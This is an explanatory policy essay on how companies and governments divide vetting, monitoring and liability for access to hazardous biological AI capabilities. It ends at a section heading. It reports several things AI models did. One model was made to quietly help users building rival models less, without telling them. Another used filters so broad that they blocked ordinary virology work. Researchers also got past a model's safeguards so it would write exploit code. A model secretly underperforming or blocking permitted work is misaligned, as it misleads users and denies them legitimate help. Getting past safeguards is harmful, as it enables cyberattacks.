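# Who should control access to hazardous biological AI capabilities: dividing the work and the responsibility between companies and governments

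## What is being restricted, and the tasks that controlled access involves

Managed access to biological AI means that only vetted users can reach an AI system's strongest biological abilities, under recorded conditions, and that the provider can withdraw their access. AI developers adopted it because systems that speed up vaccine and drug research could also help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users for advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Governments also have a stake in who gets access, because many already regulate work with dangerous pathogens and they would have to manage any outbreak. Nobody has settled who should vet users, decide on access, pay for the process, or be held responsible if a vetted user does harm.

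The systems in question come in two kinds. A general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, answers in text and can carry out long tasks in many fields. A biological AI tool learns from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological material.

### Why biology is hard to sort

Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning the same facts serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* gives the example of live vaccines, which a laboratory can develop only by growing the pathogen it wants to stop. Anthropic points out that captopril, a blood-pressure drug, came out of research on snake-venom toxins that make human blood pressure crash. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told reporters that the information behind a bioweapon is also behind its antidote or vaccine.

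In a June 2026 test, Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Its newest models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This is good news for gene therapy, but Anthropic warned that the same ability could also help malicious users design dangerous viruses.

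The usual defence is a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as hazardous. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that month, it set the classifiers so broadly that most requests about biology and chemistry went to an older, weaker model. The company said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about virology. A virologist would have triggered them constantly. Anthropic later rewrote the biology classifiers to let more ordinary work through.

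Better classifiers will reduce this problem but probably can't eliminate it, because a classifier works only from text. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may type the same sentence, and Anthropic expects sophisticated adversaries to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The two people differ in who they are, where they work and what their project is for, and managed access is a way to use that information when deciding what to allow.

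The technical difference between what checked users and other users receive can be small. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected partners, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the filters switched off, so the restriction applies to the answers those filters would block.

### Who makes the models, and what anyone can control

Control depends heavily on where a model runs. A few large companies make the strongest general-purpose models and mostly keep them on their own computers or those of cloud partners. Users send requests over the internet, so the company can record the requests, filter the answers and close an account. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, then run and alter the model outside the developer's control.

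Biological AI tools are much more often open. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that counted 1,107 of them in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools that the surveyors examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The surveyors found no correlation between a tool's usefulness for misuse and its accessibility, which suggests that developers had not been restricting access to the riskier tools.

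The makers differ too, and many are academics. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes the pressure on them to publish and the lack of any standard safety measure to follow. A capable tool also doesn't need a giant company's computing budget. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, describes how a relatively lightweight model, tuned on good genomic or structural data, can design new viruses that infect bacteria. A university group that posts such a model online seldom has anyone whose job is to vet the people who download it.

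The distinction between the two kinds is becoming less clear, though. In 2024, Pannu and colleagues saw signs that general-purpose models could help people operate specialised biological tools. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5, given protein-design software and no human help, matched or beat skilled human operators. Restricting a hosted general-purpose model therefore also withholds expert help with tools that anyone can download, but it doesn't restrict the tools themselves.

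### How much the models help

The case for restricting anything depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available resources, such as a search engine. Uplift studies measure quite different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term for such studies because the word specifies neither the design nor the quantity measured. This ambiguity matters here because the main results seem to conflict.

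The most direct test took place in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work, without instruction, on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 had access to the internet alone, and 77 also had access to the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

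With so few completions, one or two lucky participants could change the result of that comparison, as Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about a third of the time. They therefore pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis, and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even a reduction in success, but it probably excludes a very large benefit for those models and those users. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

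The results are different for work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without access to several models. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and a little over 17% with them, roughly three and a half times higher. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio. On three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison, assisted novices beat experts who had only the internet, and nine in ten of the assisted novices gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. But ten people answered most of the written questions, and the study involved no laboratory work.

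Planning exercises fall somewhere in between, and mostly show little uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for Amazon's evaluation of an unreleased model, 139 of them working on biology. Expert graders, who did not know which plans had AI help, found no material uplift in biology. The threshold for material uplift was high, since an improvement had to be statistically significant and worth at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting a plan and for people revising one. Nobody carried out a plan, so the grades are expert guesses about what would work.

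The laboratory result offers little reassurance about models released in 2026, and the researchers who ran the study caution against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for the biosecurity group SecureBio in collaboration with the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials for one task. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Much of the failure therefore came before the hands-on stage, in choices where the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The 29 may have been the abler participants, so 12 in 29 is best taken as a ceiling on the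 success rate if everyone had received correct advice. Even so, the null result depends partly on the older models' errors, so it can't be applied to models that no longer make them.

Researchers disagree about whether tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice at the bench, is still a substantial barrier to misuse. Chan and colleagues think it is. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since 55% of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the trial's researchers had expected to need a mentor. But the same group failed at almost everything harder, which supports Chan and colleagues.

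New laboratory evidence will come slowly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Developers replace their models faster than that. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes laboratory trials of more capable models as still at an early stage. The company's completed trial tested only written planning and was too small to produce statistically significant results.

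### Anthropic's two thresholds

All these studies concern people with little training. For funded groups with scientists and a working laboratory, the public evidence consists largely of developers' own assessments. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

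In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged it below CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Anthropic reached the same verdict on the successor model, Mythos 5.1, in September, "with some uncertainty". An outside review by MCNAIR highlighted how much that verdict depends on labour-intensive evaluations.

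These two statements about Mythos 5 are consistent only because of how Anthropic words the higher threshold. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors make novel weapons and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under the older wording, a model that gives significant uplift to well-resourced actors would be hard to place below the threshold. The change may be justified, since "help" is vague and replacing an expert is at least closer to something testable, but Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the tests and announced the result itself.

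### The nine access tasks

A laboratory developing a live vaccine might want to use a general-purpose model with the biology filter turned off. Handling its request properly involves nine tasks, starting well before the laboratory applies.

Someone has to decide which capabilities are hazardous enough to restrict, a task called *setting the threshold*. This determines whether the laboratory needs permission at all. It may not need permission for routine vaccine work if the restrictions cover only novel weapons, but it has to apply for help with everyday questions if they cover most of biology, as Fable 5's filters did at launch.

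*Verifying the person* means confirming the applicant's identity and scientific training. *Verifying the institution* means confirming that the laboratory exists, is equipped to do such work safely, and vouches for the applicant. Both checks are necessary because a real scientist can invent an affiliation and an impostor can falsely claim a real one.

Both checks can succeed without settling whether this work should go ahead. *Approving the project* takes a biologist's judgement about whether the vaccine plan is plausible and whether it needs the restricted capability or only part of it. This review might also catch an insider, a properly employed scientist with a harmful aim. Chan and colleagues single out insiders as a distinct risk because they can get past verification and monitoring.

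*Hosting* means running the model on computers where the conditions of access can be enforced. The host might be the developer, a cloud company or a public computing centre. If the laboratory instead receives its own copy of the model, whoever granted access can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it.

Once the laboratory is at work, *monitoring* means keeping records of its use and checking them for signs that the activity has drifted from the approved project or that someone has stolen the account. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days and logs each time a staff member looks at it. This is a significant drawback for the laboratory, because its requests may contain unpublished results that competitors would like to see.

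*Reporting* means passing a serious warning sign to someone outside the arrangement who can act on it, such as the police, a health agency or another AI provider. Without reporting, an applicant whom one company rejects for good reason can immediately apply to another.

*Revoking with appeal* covers the power to cut off access and a way to contest the decision. Monitoring will sometimes wrongly flag a vaccine laboratory, because vaccine work by its nature looks alarming, and a suspension mid-experiment could waste months. The appeal needs a reviewer who understands the science and preferably did not order the suspension.

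The last task is *answering for harm*. If someone uses the laboratory's access to cause an injury or an outbreak, somebody has to work out what happened, explain the decisions that allowed it, and repair the harm as far as possible, including by compensating victims.

### Four senses of responsibility

In each of these tasks, being "responsible" can mean doing the work, having the final say, paying for it, or being liable, which means that a court or regulator can make the party compensate victims or can penalise it. People who agree that "companies should be responsible" for biological access may still disagree about who should fill each of these four roles.

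Different organisations can take on the four roles. For the vaccine laboratory, a private identity-checking firm might examine the scientist's documents, a government agency might make the final decision, the AI company might cover the cost, and the laboratory's parent university might be liable if she lied. Real arrangements already mix the roles. Anthropic runs its own access programme but says that it plans to expand access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government, which, at least as worded, gives officials a say but no veto. Hindustan Times reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, a government initiative for medical research and for safeguards against weapons, will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies may fund most of a body that the state set up.

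The split affects how each party behaves. A company that earns money from every approved user and is not liable for what those users do has little reason to refuse anyone. An agency that makes the final decision but isn't harmed by delays has little reason to answer the vaccine laboratory quickly. The university in the example is in a worse position than either, because it would be liable for a scientist whose requests only the AI company can see.

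## The case for companies running access themselves

One argument for letting companies run access is that usually only the AI company can see what a vetted scientist asks its model. Any other gatekeeper would have to ask the company to filter answers and keep records, and would probably know less about the model.

Companies need records because they can seldom learn much from a single request. Anthropic's safety reasons for keeping records for 30 days are that they help it find attacks that a user spreads over many requests and harmless requests that its filters wrongly caught. A licensing office would see neither, because it would have only the vaccine laboratory's application form and perhaps a yearly report. If the laboratory's work moved away from the approved project, the office would learn of it only if somebody told it.

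A developer can also correct a mistake quickly. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a hidden safeguard, unrelated to biology, that made the model less helpful to people building rival frontier models without telling them. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes the outcry that followed. Within days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Correcting the biology filters took about two months because Anthropic had to retrain a classifier. An engineering fix can therefore take much longer than a decision, but both are fast compared with rewriting a regulation.

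The models change quickly too. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that a third version was available to vetted users by November. At that pace, if a regulator needed six months to clear a model for biological work, Anthropic would have replaced the model twice before the review ended.

Withdrawing access is even simpler. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn a user, or to slow, limit, suspend or terminate the account, on suspicion of a violation alone. Closing an account prevents further use but doesn't remove the answers the user already has.

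In its action plan for biological defence, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI says it expects biological capabilities to keep spreading and wants trusted partners to build defences before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm. On this view, slow approval reduces safety as well as convenience, because an outbreak-detection team loses part of its head start every month it waits for access. The strength of this argument depends on the length of the head start, and the plan gives no estimate of it. Getting tools to defenders quickly may matter more than perfect vetting if an equally capable open-weight model is a few months away, but if it is several years away, there is time to vet people properly.

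Companies also lose business when they are too cautious. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash when users learned that Fable 5 rerouted questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Government agencies rarely face this pressure. However, it pushes companies mainly towards looser filters, because customers who are needlessly blocked can complain or leave, while most of the people whom a biological attack would harm are not customers.

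### OpenAI's programmes

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The safeguards for such models hindered some legitimate researchers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes the company's remedy, a less restricted version of its services for selected institutions.

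Only institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI can qualify, and they request an application from their account representative there. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, other signs of good governance, and how they plan to use the models. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks help with weaponisation and monitors for abuse.

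GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, is a separate model for life-science research rather than a general model with looser filters. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind* page describes two routes to access. Businesses go through a governance review and use the model under deployment controls meant for large organisations. Government and public-health teams apply for reviewed access, which covers research, preparedness and resilience work with a clear public benefit.

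The third stage, Rosalind Biodefense, followed in May 2026. According to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for developers who build defences, such as outbreak modelling or early-detection tools. One of the first was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is developing software to spot dangerous DNA orders. Academic groups, nonprofits, government-affiliated teams and "mission-driven companies" can apply from anywhere in the world.

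OpenAI also opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners with "approved" public-health and biodefence missions, though it doesn't say who approves the missions. Its partners include the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine development.

The June 2026 action plan turns these programmes into a general policy. OpenAI wants partners with the right mission, expertise, governance and safeguards. Their access comes with monitoring, controls on users and rules for the organisation, and OpenAI can narrow or revoke it later. Government teams get a separate pathway for tightly defined work by authorised users, with strong data protection and expert review of the scientific results. These requirements are sensible, but a laboratory couldn't tell from the plan or the programme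 pages whether it needed a particular biosafety certificate or a named security officer.

OpenAI keeps the central decisions about access for itself: how capable a model must be before it needs restricting, which institutions to trust, what conditions to impose and when to withdraw access. Most of what it asks of governments concerns other work: identifying priority threats, paying for facilities where scientists can validate results, creating secure test environments, modernising procurement and supporting manufacturing. It also invites national laboratories and standards bodies to help check results and define shared benchmarks, and promises to keep supporting independent tests by government AI institutes.

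Governments therefore appear in the plan as funders, testers and customers. Easier procurement would help OpenAI's sales, but it may still be a good idea, because a health agency that takes a year to buy a tool won't have it when an outbreak starts.

OpenAI does let the US government set one of the rules it applies. Its approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger harmful abilities, as defined by a US executive order "or any successor U.S. government framework". If the government changes that definition, OpenAI's rule changes too.

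### Anthropic's filters and the August change

Anthropic has used one underlying model with two sets of filters for each version, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it began blocking much more in June 2026 because it was worried about well-resourced groups using its models for highly risky research, and because the models had become better at real scientific tasks. A filter that looks for questions about weapons can miss a skilled team that asks only for help with laboratory science.

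Anthropic also had a commercial reason for making the filters so broad. It wanted people in other fields to have Fable 5 sooner, and refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Releasing the model with broad filters may well have been the right choice overall, but it restricted biologists' use so that everyone else could have access earlier, and nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

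On 7 August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filters. Its staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In the company's own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model.

Scientists gained less than that figure suggests. The requests that now get through are mostly everyday ones, such as interpreting a blood test, understanding symptoms or learning biology for a course, along with some clinical work by health professionals. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, the weaker model, so the vaccine laboratory would have noticed little difference. Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the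 85% as a reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is narrower than the August claim and probably a better guide to what changed.

A fall in needless blocks also doesn't measure how many threats the classifier misses. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no miss rate alongside the 85% figure. Publishing a miss rate could help attackers, which is a reason to withhold it, but an independent tester could check it privately. The announcement doesn't mention any such tester.

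### The Life Sciences Verification Program

The solution for professional biologists is vetted access. Anthropic's plan in June was to enrol a small number of researchers and remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for them. By 27 August, it had enrolled the first participants in a programme that it was setting up "in partnership with the US government". Anthropic named this the Life Sciences Verification Program when it launched Mythos 5.1 in September, alongside a similar programme for cybersecurity.

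By then Anthropic had changed the design slightly. Vetted life scientists would get safeguards meant for professional research and development instead of having the biology safeguards removed, and every other safeguard would stay in place. This is safer because the company keeps some filtering even for people it has decided to trust. The programme also covers the Opus and Sonnet lines, which suggests that the weaker models' filters hinder researchers too.

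Secondary reports describe a standard grade of use for teams, renewed every year, and a high-risk grade for single projects, renewed every six months, with Anthropic and the user sharing responsibility for monitoring. Anthropic's September announcement doesn't include these terms, and its usage policy refers applicants to each programme's own eligibility criteria, so the details are best treated as provisional. If they are right, the high-risk grade comes closest to the project approval that a biosafety committee would recognise.

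The government's role is unclear. In June Anthropic spoke only of consulting the US government, but by late August it was describing a partnership. In September it offered Mythos 5.1 only to some US organisations and said it was coordinating with the government to add others in the US and abroad. In these announcements, Anthropic did not name the agency involved or say whether officials check applicants, see the projects or can refuse anyone.

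Officials have some power over who gets access. After an export-control order interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic restored it to a group of US organisations only with the government's approval. But that power comes from export law, and it isn't evidence that anyone in government reviews a virologist's application. The record shows at most that the government helped design the programme, has a say in how fast it grows and can stop the model from reaching certain users altogether.

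By November, life scientists could apply through the programme for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic still described its users as a set of vetted organisations, so a scientist without the backing of an institution would probably struggle to get access.

### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic decides which biologists may use its strongest model, and it also wants to do its own biology research. A Reuters investigation, published in Business Standard as *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug programme*, reports that the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments near San Francisco, bought the biotechnology startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock and added the head of the drugmaker Novartis to its board. In June, Anthropic announced that it planned to start drug programmes.

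In June, before the biology access programme opened, Anthropic reported that its protein-design experts had used Mythos 5 on 14 targets and found strong drug candidates for nine of them, and that it was investigating those candidates further. A small biotechnology firm that applies for access may therefore have to describe its project to a possible competitor, and then send that competitor its research questions.

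Anthropic says it won't use the retained records to train new Claude models or for any purpose except safety. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said the company's early drug work would be in areas traditional companies don't find financially attractive, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the new laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery. Business Standard reports no case of Anthropic turning away a rival, so the concern is about the company's incentives rather than anything it has done. But applicants have to take these assurances on trust, and a firm whose main asset is an unpublished molecule may reasonably want more.

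In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a forthcoming system that keeps a customer's data in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic's automated checks still run on that data, but by default the customer does any human review. A biotechnology firm using the system would have much less reason to worry about its secrets.

It would also be reviewing its own staff. If one of its scientists intends harm, the warning might go first to colleagues who know and trust him, or who would prefer to avoid a scandal. The developer thus loses some of its direct view of what people do with the model, which was the first advantage cited for company control. Automated checks can restore some of it, but how much depends on when a warning also reaches Anthropic.

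OpenAI has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because it vets the customers it sells to. The conflict is weaker for sponsored access under Rosalind Biodefense, because OpenAI gains less directly from approving users who pay nothing.

### Different rules at each company

The companies have set different rules for who can get access. In September 2026 a university group in Kenya with a plan for outbreak detection could apply to Rosalind Biodefense, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations. An American drug company with no biodefence project could try GPT-Rosalind's business route or register its interest with Anthropic, and might get different answers. Google DeepMind also does its own vetting, so there are at least three separate sets of decisions.

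This variety has some benefits. If one company wrongly refuses the Kenyan group, the mistake does less harm when another might accept it. Companies can also learn from one another's experiments while nobody yet knows the right criteria. But an attacker can also apply to several companies, and he needs only one to accept him. If the models are similarly capable, the arrangement protects the public only about as well as the least careful company does.

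Sharing information between companies would help. OpenAI says it works with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI, but its Rosalind Biodefense announcement mentions no common criteria and no way to warn other developers about a refused applicant. If companies shared a list of refused applicants, though, one company's error could shut a legitimate scientist out everywhere.

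### Refusals without reasons

OpenAI says it considers "a range of governance and safety indicators" for its Special Access Program. Its help page doesn't say how the company weighs them, or whether a rejected institution will learn which one it failed. A laboratory rejected for lacking a security policy could write one in a month if it knew that was the reason.

Companies have a reason to keep their warning signs secret, since a published list would show attackers what to avoid. This doesn't justify secrecy about basic requirements, such as who may apply and what security an institution needs, because an honest laboratory can meet them and an impostor would find them hard to fake.

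Anthropic is more open about individual requests. It tells users whenever Fable passes a request to a weaker model, and says in its usage policy that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. But users still learn about restrictions only when a company decides to tell them, and in the case of June's hidden safeguard, the company did so only after a public outcry.

The written rules also leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic's usage policy forbids modifying biological agents to "adjust or optimize" their virulence, among other properties. Read literally, this covers weakening a virus to make a live vaccine, which Anthropic surely doesn't intend. Somebody at the company has to decide what the rule should cover. If a vaccine laboratory is refused without an explanation, it can't know whether Anthropic distrusted its staff, disliked its project or applied the rule too literally.

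### Small and foreign laboratories

Laboratories without access lose more as the models improve. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to chosen targets in the body, an early step in making many modern drugs, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Anthropic chose to publish these results about its own product, although outsiders did the measuring. If the results hold up in ordinary use, a laboratory with access could test far fewer designs for each one that works, and an unvetted competitor would fall behind even if its science were just as good.

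Large institutions find it easier to pass the checks because they have security staff, biosafety committees and lawyers, and often an existing contract with the AI company. A five-person startup may be just as trustworthy but have none of these.

Both companies have tried to widen access. OpenAI's sponsored programme removes the price barrier and accepts applications worldwide, but it's for defensive work, so a small group studying a rare inherited disease probably wouldn't qualify. In August Anthropic offered scientists around the world 10,000 free or discounted subscription places for a year, open to heads of laboratories at academic or nonprofit institutions. Any researcher can also apply to Anthropic for credits of up to $50,000 per project. Neither of Anthropic's offers solves this problem, because biologists and chemists on these plans still got only the weaker Opus models.

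The weaker models are catching up, however. On a protein-design test in Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted users in September, scored 79.1%. An excluded laboratory might not get that performance from Opus, because it would use it with the safeguards on. But the comparison shows that a restriction based on a model's name can quickly go out of date. The next Opus may need the controls that the last Mythos had, and under the present arrangement Anthropic decides whether to apply them.

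### What companies can't know

A company can check an applicant's passport, call her university and read her research plan, but it can't look up whether an intelligence service is already watching her or whether her institute secretly works for a foreign weapons programme.

This gap is especially awkward for Anthropic, because well-resourced groups are one of its main reasons for blocking so much biology. As evidence of the danger, Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's judgement, in its published threat assessment for 2026, that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A published report can justify a general policy, but it's little help in assessing a particular application. A state programme could put forward a real scientist with genuine publications, a job at a real institute and a believable project, and she would pass every check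 that a company can carry out by itself.

Both companies would answer that they don't work alone. OpenAI's listed partners include the UK AI Security Institute, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models with their developers. The outside help OpenAI describes is with testing models before release. This improves decisions about which capabilities to restrict, but it doesn't help OpenAI determine whether an applicant is lying.

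Anthropic's partnership with the US government might close the gap if officials check applicants' names against classified intelligence. Anthropic hasn't said in its announcements whether they do. If they do, the Life Sciences Verification Program is no longer purely company-run in the respect that matters most for catching state-backed applicants. Otherwise, Anthropic is screening applicants for links to adversaries it can describe only in general terms.

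### Who does each task

Under the company-run model, the developer does most of the nine access tasks itself. Reporting and answering for harm are the least developed tasks. In its usage policy, Anthropic promises to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, but the policy's section on weapons contains no similar promise about someone who seems to be preparing a biological attack. The company might well call the police in such a case anyway.

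| Task | Who does it when companies run access |
|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The developer, under its own safety framework; OpenAI borrows the US government's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Verifying the person | The developer, which may lean on the institution to vouch for its staff |
| Verifying the institution | The developer, looking at governance, biosafety and security |
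| Approving the project | The developer; Anthropic hasn't said in its launch announcements whether US officials take part |
| Hosting | The developer or its cloud partners |
| Monitoring | The developer; under Anthropic's new system for business customers, the customer does the human review by default |
| Reporting | The developer, at its own discretion unless a law requires more |
| Revoking with appeal | The developer revokes; OpenAI's action plan mentions no appeal |
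| Answering for harm | Nobody in particular; neither company's programme announcement mentions compensating victims |

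## The case for governments deciding who gets access

The main argument for letting governments decide who gets access is that they can find out more about applicants than companies can. Officials can check a name against classified files and against criminal and immigration records that are closed to companies. US law already relies on checks like these for the most dangerous pathogens, which only registered institutions and cleared people may hold.

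Anthropic accepts that governments know things it doesn't, and its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits them with "deep expertise in national security areas". According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic had chosen those partners itself. The nature of the link isn't public, so it's hard to judge whether the officials were right, but a company's own vetting could easily miss a link of this kind.

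Governments can also pass a law requiring every developer in the country to make the same checks, so that an applicant refused by one company couldn't turn to a laxer one. But the law couldn't recall an open-weight model that somebody had published abroad.

The last argument for government control is that the people at risk should have a say in who gets access. A biological attack would harm people who have never used an AI model or accepted a company's terms. They can vote out a government but not a company's board. This check is limited, because few elections will be decided by who got access to a virology model. Still, legislators can at least question the officials and change the law.

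Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees with much of this. In June 2026 he wrote that government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Within days, the US government had cut off access to his company's newest models without any such protection in place.

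### The June 2026 export-control order

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Developers and officials would choose those early partners together. This part of the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

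Anthropic gave officials a preview of its new model before release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order that followed covered everything the two models could do, even though the finding had nothing to do with biology.

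Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent that order to Anthropic on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

Press accounts differ on Lutnick's reasons for the restrictions. Dawn reported that he feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both descriptions of the letter are probably fair. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a rule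 about military intelligence but didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The two sides also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that the bypass was enough to make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model in the company's own tests, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the federal testing body, examined Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

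Anthropic had to comply at once but couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign. Within hours it suspended both models for everyone.

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. Fable 5 stayed offline, but on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions named in an annex to his letter, including large companies and government agencies. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He could change the list at any time, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

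Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose any malicious use of either model. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it flagged harmless coding requests more often.

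### Whether export law covers using a model

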